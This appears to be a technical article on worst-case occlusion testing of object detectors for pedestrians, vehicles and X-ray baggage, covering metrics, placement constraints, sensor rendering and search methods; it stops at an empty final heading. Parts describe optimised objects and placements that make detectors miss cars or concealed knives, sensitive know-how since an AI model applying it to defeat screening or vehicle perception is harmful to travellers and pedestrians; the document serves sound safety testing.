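# Worst-case occlusion testing of object detectors in safety-critical settings

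## Object detectors, occlusion and average scores

Worst-case occlusion testing examines object detectors, the programs that find and label things in images. The tester moves other objects around the target, which is the object to be found, and looks for the arrangement that makes the detector miss it, rather than scoring the detector on a fixed collection of images. The method matters most where a miss can hurt someone, as when a detector looks for knives in X-ray images of baggage, or for pedestrians so that a car can brake. An occluder is an object that hides part of another object from the sensor, or overlaps it in an X-ray image. A placement is the position, and where relevant the orientation, of an object that the test adds or moves.

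### From boxes to hits and misses

A modern detector is a neural network. For each image it returns a list of rectangles, or bounding boxes, each with a class label such as "pedestrian" and a confidence between 0 and 1. The network usually returns many overlapping boxes for one object, so a step called non-maximum suppression keeps the box with the highest confidence, deletes every other box that overlaps it by more than a set amount, and repeats this with the remaining boxes. A confidence threshold then removes boxes with low confidence.

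To decide whether a surviving box is right, evaluators compare it with a box drawn by a human annotator. They calculate intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. Two boxes of equal size, one shifted sideways by a third of its width, have an IoU of 0.5. That is the usual minimum for pedestrians, and Braun, Krebs and colleagues (2018) justify it in *The EuroCity Persons Dataset* by how much a body changes shape. If several boxes meet the minimum for one person, the one with the highest confidence counts as the hit and the rest count as false alarms. A target with no matching box above the confidence threshold is a miss.

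Both clean-up steps, confidence thresholding and non-maximum suppression, can cause misses. In *The Impact of Partial Occlusion on Pedestrian Detectability*, Gilroy, Mullins and colleagues (2022) ran two detectors on one picture of a partly hidden pedestrian. Faster R-CNN returned four boxes, with 88% confidence in the correct one. SSD returned 84, with 22% confidence in the correct one, so any threshold above 0.22 would have discarded that box and caused a miss. In crowds, non-maximum suppression can remove correct boxes. Braun and colleagues found that their detector lost some pedestrians who were less than 40% hidden because a neighbour's box overlapped theirs too much.

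### The scores

Write *tp* for correct boxes (true positives), *fp* for false alarms (false positives) and *fn* for misses (false negatives). Precision is *tp*/(*tp* + *fp*), the share of the detector's boxes that are right. Recall is *tp*/(*tp* + *fn*), the share of targets found, and the miss rate is 1 minus recall. All of them move with the threshold. Take an invented test set of ten images containing 20 pedestrians, and one detector at three thresholds:

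| Threshold | Correct boxes | False alarms | Precision | Recall | Miss rate | False alarms per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.0 |
| 0.5 | 15 | 1 | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| 0.2 | 18 | 10 | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 1.0 |

Average precision summarises this trade-off in one number. Braun and colleagues calculated it by taking eleven recall levels (0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1), finding the best precision at each level or higher, and averaging the results. In the example, the best precision is 1.00 at the six levels up to 0.5, 0.94 at the next two, 0.64 at the two after that, and 0 at full recall, which no threshold reaches. The average is 0.83. Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of this figure over all object classes, so it equals average precision when pedestrians are the only class. For mAP50, a hit requires an IoU of at least 0.5, while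 mAP50:95 averages over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95.

Pedestrian researchers mostly prefer the log-average miss rate, for which lower is better:

$$\mathrm{LAMR}=\exp\Big(\frac{1}{9}\sum_{f}\log mr(f)\Big)$$

Here *f* takes nine values for the rate of false alarms per image, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale from 0.01 to 1, and *mr(f)* is the miss rate at the threshold whose false-alarm rate is closest to *f* without exceeding it. With only three reference rates (0.01, 0.1 and 1), the example gives the cube root of 0.50 × 0.25 × 0.10, or about 23%. The score combines miss rates from nine thresholds, but a car runs its detector at only one, so the score is not the share of pedestrians that the car would miss.

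These numbers don't show which pedestrians the detector missed. Suppose four of the 20 people stood mostly behind other objects, and all four are among the five misses at threshold 0.5. Overall recall is still 0.75, even though recall for those four people is zero.

### Three meanings of "heavily occluded"

The natural remedy is to score occluded targets separately by visible fraction, which is the share of a target's area visible to the sensor. Heavy occlusion means a low visible fraction, but the threshold varies by dataset.

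For CityPersons, a set of 5,000 street images from 27 cities, Zhang, Benenson and Schiele (2017) had annotators draw a line from the top of each person's head to the point between the feet, guessing where necessary. Software turned the line into a full-body box of fixed proportions and fitted a second box tightly around the visible pixels. The visible fraction, which the paper confusingly calls the "occlusion ratio", is the area of the second box divided by the area of the first. This measure is crude because it uses boxes. A lamp post across the middle of a body hardly changes it, since the visible parts on either side still span nearly the whole box.

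In EuroCity Persons, which covers 31 cities, annotators estimated by eye how much of each person was hidden and sorted the estimates into bands. KITTI, an older driving benchmark, describes its occlusion levels in words, without percentages. Its official page, cvlibs' *Object Detection Evaluation 2012*, also reports that people failed to recognise about 2% of the boxes in the hard category.

| Dataset | Ordinary cases | Heavily occluded cases |
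|---|---|---|
| CityPersons | "Reasonable": at most 35% hidden, 50 pixels or taller | Visible fraction below 0.65; some papers also require at least 0.2 |
| EuroCity Persons | "Reasonable": less than 40% hidden, taller than 40 pixels | "Occluded": 40–80% hidden, taller than 40 pixels |
| KITTI | "Fully visible" (easy) or up to "partly occluded" (moderate) | Up to "difficult to see" (hard) |

A pedestrian who is 38% hidden counts as heavily occluded in CityPersons but as an ordinary case in EuroCity Persons. The EuroCity benchmark reports scores on three subsets, and none of them includes pedestrians who are more than 80% hidden.

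Even studies that use CityPersons define heavy occlusion differently. Feifel, Franke and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection*, define it as a visible fraction from 0 to 0.65. *Mean Height Aided Post-Processing for Pedestrian Detection* (2024) uses 0.2 to 0.65 as its standard and marks exceptions with a footnote, while Gilroy and colleagues list 35% to 75% hidden. The 2022 and 2024 papers give the detector CSP the same heavy score, 49.3%, despite their different definitions, so one of the two labels is probably wrong. Small differences between published heavy scores are therefore not very reliable.

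### The gap on CityPersons

The difference between ordinary and heavy cases is not small. These are log-average miss rates in per cent, as Feifel and colleagues and Huang, Chiu and Su (2025), in *Pedestrian Detection based on Visible Guided Occlusion Handling*, compiled them:

| Detector | Year | Reasonable | Heavy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSP | 2019 | 11.0 | 49.3 |
| APD | 2020 | 8.8 | 46.6 |
| F2DNet | 2022 | 8.7 | 32.6 |
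| LSFM | 2023 | 8.5 | 31.9 |
| MTOM | 2024 | 8.3 | 27.1 |
| VGPD | 2025 | 7.7 | 32.0 |

F2DNet's miss rate nearly quadruples when the pedestrians are heavily occluded. *F2DNet* (2022) also reports a slightly better miss rate of 26.2% on heavily occluded pedestrians for a version with progressive fine-tuning. Both results are now dated, but the ratio of the heavy-occlusion miss rate to the miss rate on reasonable cases has changed little. It was about four and a half for CSP in 2019 and a little over four for VGPD in 2025. Progress has also been uneven. The best model in *CLIP-Guided Adaptable Self-Supervised Learning for Human-Centric Visual Tasks* (2026) scored 9.2% on reasonable cases and 37.4% on heavily occluded ones, which is worse than F2DNet's 26.2%.

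A buyer who chose by the headline column would pick VGPD over MTOM and get the detector that does worse on hidden people. Braun and colleagues produced a starker reversal by changing only the training examples. Their Faster R-CNN, trained only on people less than 40% hidden, scored 7.3% on the reasonable subset of EuroCity Persons and 52.0% on the occluded subset. Adding people up to 80% hidden worsened the reasonable score to 8.1% and improved the occluded score to 33.9%.

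More recent work gives plain miss rates. In *Occlusion for Free*, Onyenweaku, Adele and colleagues (2026) trained YOLOv8x, a widely used but not the newest YOLO detector, on KITTI. Its overall mAP50 for pedestrians was 0.88. It missed 3% of fully visible pedestrians, 10% of partly occluded ones and 27% of largely occluded ones. In *DensePed-Lite*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared small real-time detectors on CityPersons. Their own detector had the best recall of those with up to four million parameters, at 0.529, while the recent YOLO26n reached 0.496. Each therefore missed about half of the annotated pedestrians at the threshold used. Wang and colleagues followed the protocol of COCO, a general-purpose image benchmark, so these recall figures cannot be converted into the log-average miss rates above.

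Occlusion itself makes detectors worse, but a benchmark's raw gap between visible and hidden pedestrians may somewhat overstate its effect, because hidden pedestrians in street photographs also tend to be harder to detect in other ways. In the KITTI images that Onyenweaku and colleagues used, hidden pedestrians stood 16.9 metres away on average, against 13.2 for visible ones. Gilroy and colleagues tried to separate the causes by building a test set of 820 people, from 0 to 99% hidden, some of them behind objects pasted into the picture. All seven detectors tested got worse as the hidden share rose. Most began to miss many people once more than half of the body was hidden, and RetinaNet did so from about 30%.

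A detector can perform quite differently on two people with the same visible fraction, because it also matters which part of the body is hidden. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) reports that hiding any body joint raises the miss rate significantly, and describes a typical case as a person behind a low, wide obstacle with only the head and upper body in view. Braun and colleagues found that the opposite case, with the head hidden, was particularly hard for their detector, and attributed this to its rarity in the training images.

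### What a miss costs

In baggage X-rays, unlike street images, an occluder adds its own shadow to the target's rather than blocking it, because the beam passes through every object in its path and each one weakens it. In *Illicit object detection in X-ray imaging using deep learning techniques*, Cani, Diou and colleagues (2025) name clutter and overlap among the main obstacles to automatic screening. Most scanners in service take a single flat view, so there is no second angle to help separate overlapping objects. Among public test sets, OPIXray, which consists mainly of knives, grades its images by occlusion level, and PIDray has a separate "hidden" portion for deliberately concealed items.

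If the detector misses a knife, the bag goes through unless the human operator notices the knife, and Cani and colleagues list fatigue, stress and monotony among the reasons operators fail. Lowering the detector's threshold would reduce misses but increase false alarms. Only 0.85% of the more than one million scans in SIXray contain a prohibited item. At that rate, a detector that found every prohibited item but also flagged one in twenty innocent bags would raise about six false alarms for every real item.

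For a car, the cost of a miss is distance. Feifel and colleagues work out how far ahead an automatic braking system must detect a pedestrian at 30 km/h (8.33 metres per second):

$$d = d_s + d_v + \left\lceil\frac{v^2}{2\mu g}\right\rceil + \lceil v\,t\rceil = 2 + 4 + 12 + 4 = 22 \text{ metres}$$

The terms are a safety margin, the distance from the rear axle to the front of the car, the braking distance on a surface with a low friction coefficient μ of 0.3, and the distance covered during a processing time *t* of 0.4 seconds, the last two rounded up. Each extra tenth of a second without a correct box adds 0.83 metres to the distance covered. A miss in one frame may do no harm if the next frame corrects it, but a miss that lasts as long as the object is occluded can use up the whole margin.

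False alarms matter too, because they make the car brake for nothing. Braun and colleagues wrote in 2018 that driver assistance could tolerate finding only about 90% of pedestrians if there were practically no false alarms, since the driver was there to catch the rest. A driverless car has nobody to do that, yet the standard score gives the dangerous cases no extra weight. Feifel and colleagues point out that the reasonable subset can leave out a person standing directly in front of the vehicle if the visible fraction calculated from the boxes is too low, while counting a distant person on the pavement in full.

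### What the tester can see, and what a test set can hold

How a tester finds bad arrangements depends on access to the model. With white-box access, the tester can inspect the model's internals, including its weights, and calculate which small changes to the image would lower the detector's confidence. With black-box access, the tester submits an image and sees only the output, which may be boxes and confidences or perhaps just whether an alarm sounds. A developer has white-box access to its own model. An outside laboratory testing a commercial scanner often does not, so it must either work from outputs alone or search on a surrogate model, a detector it can inspect, and hope that the real one fails on the same arrangements.

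Collecting more images does not remove the need to search, because a dataset contains only the scenes that happened to pass the camera. EuroCity Persons took every 80th frame from 53 hours of driving, about 47,300 images, and rare arrangements remained rare. The number of possible arrangements is far larger. If one occluder can take any of 400 positions and 12 orientations around a target, it has 4,800 possible placements. Three different occluders have 4,800³, or about 110 billion, possible combinations. A detector that processed 100 images a second would need 35 years to go through them, for one target in one scene. A worst-case test reports the most harmful allowed placement it finds, but it can try only a tiny fraction of these combinations within its search budget, which is the number of detector runs or simulations it may use.

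## What counts as a valid worst-case test

The validity of a worst-case test depends on which placements it allows and how it turns each one into a sensor reading. If these rules are too loose, the search will report "failures" in scenes that could never exist or in which a person couldn't find the target either.

### The test as an optimisation

Take a scene *S*, which contains the target and everything around it, and an added object *o* with placement *p*. The sensor model *R* turns the whole arrangement into an image or another sensor reading, and the detector *f* turns that reading into boxes. A loss *L* compares the boxes with the target's true box *y*, and is higher the worse the detector does. The worst-case placement is

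$$p^{*}=\underset{p\in A(S)}{\arg\max}\;L\big(f(R(S,o_p)),\,y\big)$$

where *A(S)* is the set of allowed placements. A simple loss is 1 − *c*, where *c* is the highest confidence of any box that matches the target, or 0 if no box matches. Maximising this loss is the same as minimising the detector's confidence in the target.

Suppose a scene allows 100 placements of a bin, and a detector's confidence in a pedestrian is 0.9 at 99 of them and 0.1 at the other. The average confidence is high, at 0.89, but in the worst case the detector misses the pedestrian at any sensible threshold. A test with a budget of *B* detector runs reports the highest loss among the *B* placements it tried, which can't exceed the true maximum over all allowed placements. Finding a miss therefore shows that the detector can fail in that modelled scene, but if the test finds none, an untried placement could still cause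 one.

*X-Adv* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) gives the X-ray version in nearly the same form, with the scanner as *R*, but optimises the shape of the added object as well as its location. A placement test keeps the object's shape fixed. A failure that requires a specially shaped object is weaker evidence that the detector would fail on ordinary luggage.

The tester must also decide which outputs count as failures, and published tests differ on this. *Multi-sensor Fusion Perception Systems* (Gao, Ma and colleagues, 2024) counts a car as missed only if no predicted box overlaps it, and as a location error if the best box overlaps it with an IoU of 0.5 or less. *Generating Realistic Test Scenes for V2X Communication Systems* (Guo, Gao and colleagues, 2025), which tests cars that share sensor data, counts an occlusion error whenever something partly hides the target from the car's own position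 and no predicted box has an IoU above 0.5. A half-hidden car whose best box has an IoU of 0.3 is therefore a location error in the first paper and an occlusion error in the second, so their error counts are not comparable.

For detectors that return positions in three-dimensional space, *AdvMTO* (2026) takes the highest confidence of any matching detection within one metre of the target's centre and counts a failure if that confidence is below 0.3. The detector must also have found the target before the tester changed anything. Otherwise, the test would include failures that the change did not cause. The targets were traffic cones, inserted digitally at three positions in each of 150 recorded scenes, and only 181 of the 450 cones reached 0.3 on all three detectors before any change. The excluded cones still reveal weaknesses in the detectors, so a tester should report them separately.

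Testing each candidate from many viewpoints can use up a query budget quickly. *Agent-OBJ* (2026) evaluates each candidate object with two detectors from a set of viewpoints, so each candidate uses two queries per viewpoint. With 12 viewpoints, a budget of 2,400 queries would cover only 100 candidates.

### Three situations called "occlusion"

Researchers use "occlusion" for three situations that test different things. In the first, an added object hides part of the target from the sensor. In the second, the added object stands near the target without covering it but still changes the detector's output. In the third, clutter partly hides the added object itself, which usually weakens its effect.

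The second effect is that an added object can disrupt the detection of objects it doesn't cover, because a detector also uses what lies outside an object's box. Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018), in *The Elephant in the Room*, cut an object out of one photograph, pasted it into another, and moved it across the picture in small steps, running a detector each time. They compared the boxes for the original objects with those from the unaltered picture, and counted a placement as harmful if the average overlap fell below 0.5. Across 29 images, 20.6% of placements were harmful. The figure was 6.7% for placements that covered at most 20% of any original object and 4.5% for those that covered none, so covering accounted for most of the harm, but not all of it.

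One cause is that a detector computes its features from a rectangle, and often from a wide area around it as well. In one picture, the detector labelled a partly visible cat as a zebra. Blanking everything outside the cat's box left the label unchanged, but blanking the background inside the box as well changed it to "cat". Adding random noise outside the box then changed it to "dog". Non-maximum suppression can also spread an effect, because if an added object makes the detector lose one box, a neighbouring box it had suppressed may reappear. These detectors date from 2018, and pasted objects have hard edges that real ones lack, so the percentages may not hold for current systems.

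*SABER* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) separated the situations more cleanly. It tested three detectors that combine six camera views into an overhead map of the car's surroundings. Each detector processed the original scenes, the same scenes with plain grey objects beside the vehicles, and the same scenes with objects whose surface and shape had been optimised against that detector. The researchers ran the last two conditions twice, once letting other things in the scene hide the added objects and once drawing the added objects in front of everything.

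| Detector | Can the scene hide the added objects? | mAP, original | mAP, plain objects | mAP, optimised objects | Vehicles lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVDet | No | 0.309 | 0.263 | 0.130 | 66% |
| BEVDet | Yes | 0.309 | 0.275 | 0.160 | 52% |
| BEVDet4D | No | 0.314 | 0.280 | 0.156 | 59% |
| BEVDet4D | Yes | 0.314 | 0.288 | 0.184 | 50% |
| BEVFormer | No | 0.370 | 0.340 | 0.165 | 47% |
| BEVFormer | Yes | 0.370 | 0.352 | 0.210 | 32% |

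"Vehicles lost" is the share of vehicles that the detector found beside the plain object but missed beside the optimised one, at an IoU threshold of 0.5. The plain object lowers mAP partly through occlusion. The optimised object stands in the same place and covers nearly the same pixels, so occlusion cannot explain most of the further drop. Li and colleagues also optimised the shape alone, which could have increased occlusion, but BEVDet's mAP fell only from 0.263 to 0.252.

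The rows marked "No" show how much an unrealistic image can exaggerate a failure. For BEVFormer, drawing the objects in front of everything else raised the share of vehicles it lost from 32% to 47%.

### Which placements to allow

If the added object may cover the whole target, the optimisation has a trivial answer. The search puts a large enough object in front of the pedestrian, no light from the pedestrian reaches the camera, and every detector fails, however good it is. The result says nothing about the detector. A valid test therefore needs a minimum visible fraction, and the set of allowed placements becomes something like

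$$A(S)=\{\,p:\ v(p)\ge v_{\min},\ o_p\ \text{intersects nothing},\ o_p\ \text{has physical support}\,\}$$

where *v(p)* is the visible fraction of the target after the placement.

The choice of *v*<sub>min</sub> largely determines how hard the test is. Detectors get worse as less of the target remains visible, so the search tends to settle on occluder placements that leave the visible fraction close to *v*<sub>min</sub>. A test with *v*<sub>min</sub> = 0.2 will usually find more misses than one with 0.65 on the same detector. Testers should report *v*<sub>min</sub> with the result, and preferably give results for several values. They should also state whether the visible fraction is computed from boxes or pixels.

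Where should the limit go? A reasonable principle is that the target must still be recognisable to a person. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, turned this into a requirement that a computer can check. About 2,000 people tried to recognise cars in pictures altered in eight ways, including blur, frost and changes in brightness. From their answers, the researchers estimated the largest visual change *t* that left human accuracy intact. The machine must then satisfy

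$$m(f\mid \text{altered images with change}\le t)\ \ge\ m(f\mid \text{original images})$$

where *m* is a performance measure such as accuracy. For frost, *t* was 0.84 on a scale from 0 to 1.

This method doesn't carry over directly to occlusion. Hu and colleagues demonstrated it on image classifiers, and their scale of visual change suits noise and blur, not a solid object in front of a target. An occlusion version would need its own experiment, showing people targets with many different fractions visible to find where recognition begins to fail. The requirement also concerns average performance over altered images, so a worst-case test would use only the human limit *t* and look for the worst case within it.

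The other constraints keep the scene physically possible. For solid objects on a road, Guo and colleagues first find the points that lie on the road surface from every participating vehicle's viewpoint. They then put a three-dimensional box around the new object and reject the placement if it overlaps any other object's box. Boxes are larger than the objects inside them, so this rule also rejects some possible arrangements, such as a person leaning over a car's bonnet. This makes the test slightly too lenient on the detector, but that is usually a better error than allowing two cars to occupy the same space.

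For baggage, *OneFocus* (Wen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) accepts a placement only if the item's outline lies entirely inside the bag's. This is a sensible minimum, but it uses only a two-dimensional image. Two solid items may overlap in an X-ray because one lies above the other, and the outlines don't show whether the bag has room for both. A stricter test would need the items' three-dimensional shapes.

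### From a placement to a camera image

Each pixel in a photograph shows the nearest opaque object along its line of sight. A tester who adds an object to a recorded picture must therefore work out what is in front of it and what is behind. Comparing distances alone can give the wrong answer, because a car beside the added object may be slightly closer to the camera without hiding any of it.

Li and colleagues use two checks to decide whether another object occludes the one they added to the scene. They first draw a flat box around each object in the camera image and see whether the added object's box overlaps another. If it does, they look at the scene from above and draw a wedge from the camera, at its tip, to the added object. The other object counts as an occluder only if its footprint enters this wedge. A car beside the added object can pass the first check, because the boxes overlap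 in the image, but fail the second, because it stands outside the wedge.

A segmentation model, which marks the pixels that belong to an object, then traces each occluder, and the software removes those pixels from the added object's mask. Finally, it paints the added objects onto the picture from farthest to nearest:

$$\text{new pixel}=\alpha\cdot\text{object}+(1-\alpha)\cdot\text{picture so far}$$

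Here *α* is 1 where the object is fully visible, 0 where something hides it, and between 0 and 1 along soft edges. Nearer objects are added last, so they cover farther ones. The check considers only objects that annotators have labelled, so an unlabelled tree or wall in front of the added object would not hide it.

A driving simulator such as CARLA avoids most of this work because it renders the whole scene from a three-dimensional model, which ensures the correct depth order, though its images still differ from those of a real camera. A simulator also makes it possible to measure the visible fraction of each pedestrian. Onyenweaku and colleagues did this for 3,293 pedestrians by rendering 573 CARLA frames with and without the occluders. Dividing a pedestrian's pixel count with the occluders by the count without them gives the fraction of the body that is visible, which is more accurate than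 the box ratio used for CityPersons.

### Blocked laser beams

Many vehicles also carry a LiDAR, a sensor that sends out laser beams and measures how far each one travels before it hits something. The result is a cloud of points. When a tester adds an object, the reading for each beam becomes

$$r=\min(r_{\text{scene}},\,r_{\text{object}})$$

where the two terms are the distances to the original scene and to the new object along that beam. An added object therefore contributes points on its own surface and removes the points behind it. Where the original scene is closer, the scene keeps its points and the object loses some of its own.

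If a tester adds an object's points to a lidar scan without accounting for occlusion, the scan can show a car through a wall. *What You See is What You Get* (2019) describes two ways to fix this. "Culling" deletes the new object's points wherever the scene would block the beam, while "drilling" deletes the parts of the scene that stand in the way. Drilling may be useful for training, since it keeps more of the added objects, but it is a poor choice for an occlusion test because it removes part of the occluder whose effect the tester wants to measure.

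For LiDAR, the natural counterpart of the hidden share is the share of points lost. *MR-LiDAR* (2026) measured it with real roadside sensors, by recording a vehicle's passage with and without a parked vehicle in between:

$$O=1-\frac{N_{\text{occluded}}}{N_{\text{reference}}}$$

The two recordings must be aligned, because shifting one against the other by 0.3 metres changed the ratio by up to 7.8 percentage points in 95% of the partly occluded frames. The ratio also doesn't show how many points remain. Losing 90% of 1,000 points leaves 100, which may be enough to recognise a car, but losing 90% of 50 leaves five. In the experiment, sensors with 80 and 128 beams sometimes kept tens or hundreds of points on the target, especially near the edge of the occluder, but kept fewer than ten in some deeply occluded frames. A LiDAR test should therefore report the number of remaining points as well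 as the ratio.

### Overlap in X-rays

X-rays need a different calculation because, as *BGM* (2024) points out, a pixel does not belong to a single item as it does in a camera image. According to the Beer–Lambert law, a beam of initial intensity *I*<sub>0</sub> that passes through two layers arrives with intensity

$$I=I_0\,e^{-(\phi_1+\phi_2)}=I_0\,e^{-\phi_1}\,e^{-\phi_2}$$

where *φ* is a layer's optical depth, its thickness multiplied by how strongly the material weakens the beam. The optical depths add, so the transmitted shares multiply. If one layer lets through 0.5 of the beam and another 0.4, together they let through 0.2.

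Ordinary image editing gives the wrong result here. Pasting the second layer over the first would give 0.4, and averaging them would give 0.45. Wen and colleagues single out Mixup, a common way of blending training images, and show that adding the two intensities gives 0.9 in this example. That is brighter than either layer alone, even though a second object should make the bag less transparent. Their method converts both images to optical depths, adds those, and converts the sum back.

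In an X-ray image, the fractions of the beam that overlapping objects let through multiply, so it doesn't matter which object is in front. An occluder reduces the target's contrast but never quite replaces the target. Suppose a target lets through 0.4 of the beam. Against an empty background, it differs from its surroundings by 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. Under a layer that lets through 0.5, the surroundings drop to 0.5 and the target to 0.2, so the difference is only 0.3. The target's whole outline is still in the image, so a visible fraction based on area would be 1. For X-rays, a tester should therefore limit the loss of contrast, or check that a trained person can still find the item.

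Rotating an item out of the image plane changes the thickness that each beam must cross, so rotating a flat X-ray image is only valid within that plane. *STING-BEE* (2025) used a better method, which was to rotate three-dimensional CT scans by computer, add up the attenuation along each beam, and apply the exponential attenuation law. This method assumes an ideal narrow beam and ignores scattered radiation.

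*XSeg* (2026) explains that security scanners usually take two images, one with low-energy and one with high-energy X-rays. Materials weaken the two beams by different amounts, so the scanner can estimate the material and look up a colour for it. A tester should ideally multiply the layers separately in each energy image and colour the result afterwards. Multiplying finished colour pictures is an approximation, because the colours are not beam intensities.

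### MultiTest, step by step

Gao and colleagues built most of these rules into MultiTest, a program that tests systems combining a camera with a LiDAR. It inserts cars from a library of 1,674 3D models into a recorded KITTI scene.

MultiTest first chooses a pose (a position and heading) for the new car. Earlier tools fitted a flat plane to the ground, which could include pavements and central reservations. MultiTest instead uses a neural network to identify the LiDAR points on the road, builds a surface from them, and samples positions on it. It rejects a position if the new car's bounding box contains any part of another object.

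The program then renders the car for both sensors from the same pose. A virtual LiDAR with the real sensor's settings casts beams at the model, drops a few points at random and adds measurement noise. A virtual camera renders the image, and another network adjusts the car's colours to the scene. For occlusion, MultiTest removes the LiDAR points behind the new car and draws the car only over pixels of farther objects. If an original object ends up more than 90% hidden, the program marks it "DontCare" and stops counting it. This amounts to a *v*<sub>min</sub> of 0.1 for the original objects.

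Nobody has to label the new scenes by hand. The detector should find everything it correctly found before, plus the inserted car, whose position is known. Testers call such a rule a metamorphic relation. It states how the output should change when the input changes in a known way.

To steer the search, MultiTest gives each new scene a fitness score:

$$\text{fitness}=0.5\,F_{\text{miss}}+0.25\,F_{\text{false}}+0.25\,F_{\text{location}}$$

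Each missed object adds 1 − *d*/*d*<sub>max</sub> to *F*<sub>miss</sub>, where *d* is its distance and *d*<sub>max</sub> is the LiDAR's range, so missing a closer object counts more. False alarms count similarly, but each is multiplied by its confidence. *F*<sub>location</sub> is 1 minus the IoU of the worst-fitting box. The program tries up to five poses for a car and keeps the car if the fitness rises. It then adds another car to the new scene, up to three in all.

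The weights affect what the search finds. With a LiDAR range of 100 metres, a missed car at 80 metres contributes 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, while a badly placed box with an IoU of 0.1 contributes 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.225. The program could therefore select a scene with a poor box over one with a miss. That is reasonable in a general search for faults, but a tester interested only in misses should set the other two weights to zero.

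Gao and colleagues ran MultiTest on 200 scenes and five detection systems, of which three used both sensors, one only the camera and one only LiDAR. They repeated each run five times. These are averages over the four systems tested on each task:

| Task | Insertion | Fall in average precision (points) | Missed objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3D detection | Random | 8.9 | 72 |
| 3D detection | Guided by fitness | 22.8 | 108 |
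| 2D detection | Random | 11.5 | 56 |
| 2D detection | Guided by fitness | 18.5 | 80 |

The guided search found about 1.5 times as many misses as random insertion did under the same physical rules. The averages combine systems with very different results. In 3D detection, EPNet lost 10 points of average precision and FConv lost 32.

Detectors may fail on MultiTest's scenes because the scenes look fake rather than because they are hard, so the researchers tested realism in several ways. They projected each inserted car's LiDAR box onto the picture and measured its overlap with the car's image box. The average IoU was 0.82, compared with 0.01 for a combination of two older tools that each handled one sensor. That combination produced more natural pictures by a standard measure of image quality, scoring 66 against MultiTest's 87 (lower is better). But it inserted only one car per picture, and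 MultiTest scored 63 when it did the same. Sixteen people with at least a master's degree in computing ranked MultiTest's scenes above those from three simpler versions of the program. These results don't rule out that a detector missed a rendered car it would have found in reality, but they make crude errors such as floating cars an unlikely explanation for most failures.

In a separate run on 50 scenes, with up to ten tries per car, the search program inserted one harmful car in 70% to 92% of scenes, depending on the system, but three in only 28% to 60%. Busy streets left little room for more cars. Failing to find a harmful placement in ten tries is very weak evidence that none exists in that scene. The experiments covered only cars, so they don't show how the systems would perform on pedestrians.

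### Labels that create false failures

Even with a perfectly rendered scene, a test gives a wrong result if the list of targets is wrong. CARLA knows the position of every object and can return a box for each one in the camera's field of view, including those behind buildings. Chaar, Raiyn and Weidl (2025), in *Improve bounding box in Carla Simulator*, call these "ghost boxes". If 20 pedestrians are visible and five are completely hidden behind a wall, a detector that found all 20 would have a recall of only 0.80, because the five hidden pedestrians would count as misses.

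The obvious filters delete some visible objects. One compares the distance to an object's centre with the distance in the simulator's depth image, so it deletes an object if a wall hides the centre but not the edges. Another keeps only objects that a simulated LiDAR has hit, which fails for distant objects because few beams reach them. Chaar and colleagues instead use a segmentation camera, which colours every pixel by type of object, and keep a box if at least 10% of its pixels have the right colour. For boxes that fill more than 70% of the image, they require 50%.

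Colouring by type still fails in crowds when one pedestrian completely hides another, because the hidden person's box is full of pedestrian-coloured pixels and passes the filter. *nuCarla* (Qiao, Cao and Liu, 2025) solves this with a camera that gives every individual object its own pixel value. It also reports the opposite error, in which CARLA treats some parked vehicles as scenery and gives them no label, so a detector that correctly finds one is scored as raising a false alarm. The researchers had to edit the simulator to remove these vehicles.

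*FogDrive* (2026) checked a LiDAR-based filter of this kind against a segmentation camera on 8,096 CARLA images. The filter kept at least 99% of visible vehicles within about 40 metres, but 87.8% overall. About 5% of the boxes it kept contained too few vehicle pixels to count as correct.

A labelling error rate of 5% would barely change an average score, but it affects a worst-case search far more, because a target that is impossible to detect produces the highest possible loss and the search selects for high loss. The more thorough the search, the more of its reported failures may be labelling errors. Every reported miss is worth checking again, by rendering the frame without the occluders or simply by having a person look at it.

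A filter that is too strict hides real failures. The 10% rule removes a pedestrian whose visible pixels fill 8% of the box from the labels, so a detector that misses this person is not penalized. The rule also measures visible pixels as a share of the box, not of the person. If a fully visible body fills half of its box, the rule removes anyone with a visible fraction below 0.2, even if the tester has set *v*<sub>min</sub> at 0.1.

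## Searching by sampling and selection

The simplest way to look for a harmful placement is to try many, at random or in a fixed order, and run the detector on each. This works well for a single added object. With several objects, the number of arrangements grows so quickly that the tester has to choose which ones to try.

### A grid with three bad cells

A tester might place an object in each cell of a 100-cell grid around a target, one cell at a time. If the detector misses the target for three of these positions, its average recall over the grid is 97%, but its worst-case recall is zero.

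If the tester picks cells at random, with repeats allowed, each draw has a 97% chance of landing on a harmless cell, so *n* draws all do so with probability 0.97<sup>*n*</sup>. This first falls below 5% at *n* = 99, which gives just over a 95% chance of hitting a bad cell. Random drawing is wasteful on a grid this small, since 100 runs would check every cell and drawing without repeats would take only 63. Its advantage is that the number of draws needed depends only on the share of bad cells. A grid of a million cells with 30,000 bad ones would also need 99.

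With four identical objects in distinct cells, the number of arrangements is

$$\binom{100}{4}=\frac{100\times 99\times 98\times 97}{4\times 3\times 2\times 1}=3{,}921{,}225$$

A detector that processed 100 images a second would need about 11 hours to go through the arrangements for one scene. If each arrangement required a ten-second driving simulation, one simulator would need about 15 months.

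Random sampling may or may not cope with this, depending on how many of the four objects must stand in particular cells to cause a miss:

| Objects that must be in particular cells | Share of arrangements that cause a miss | Random draws for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 74 |
| 2 | 0.12% | 2,470 |
| 3 | 0.0025% | about 121,000 |
| 4 | 0.000026% | about 11.7 million |

A greedy search needs far fewer runs. It places one object at a time, always in the most harmful free cell, which takes 100 + 99 + 98 + 97 = 394 runs. But if two objects cause a miss only together, and neither lowers the detector's confidence alone, the search has no basis for choosing where to place the first one. Random and greedy placement are the usual baselines for more elaborate methods, including reinforcement learning on X-ray baggage scans.

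### What a run without misses implies

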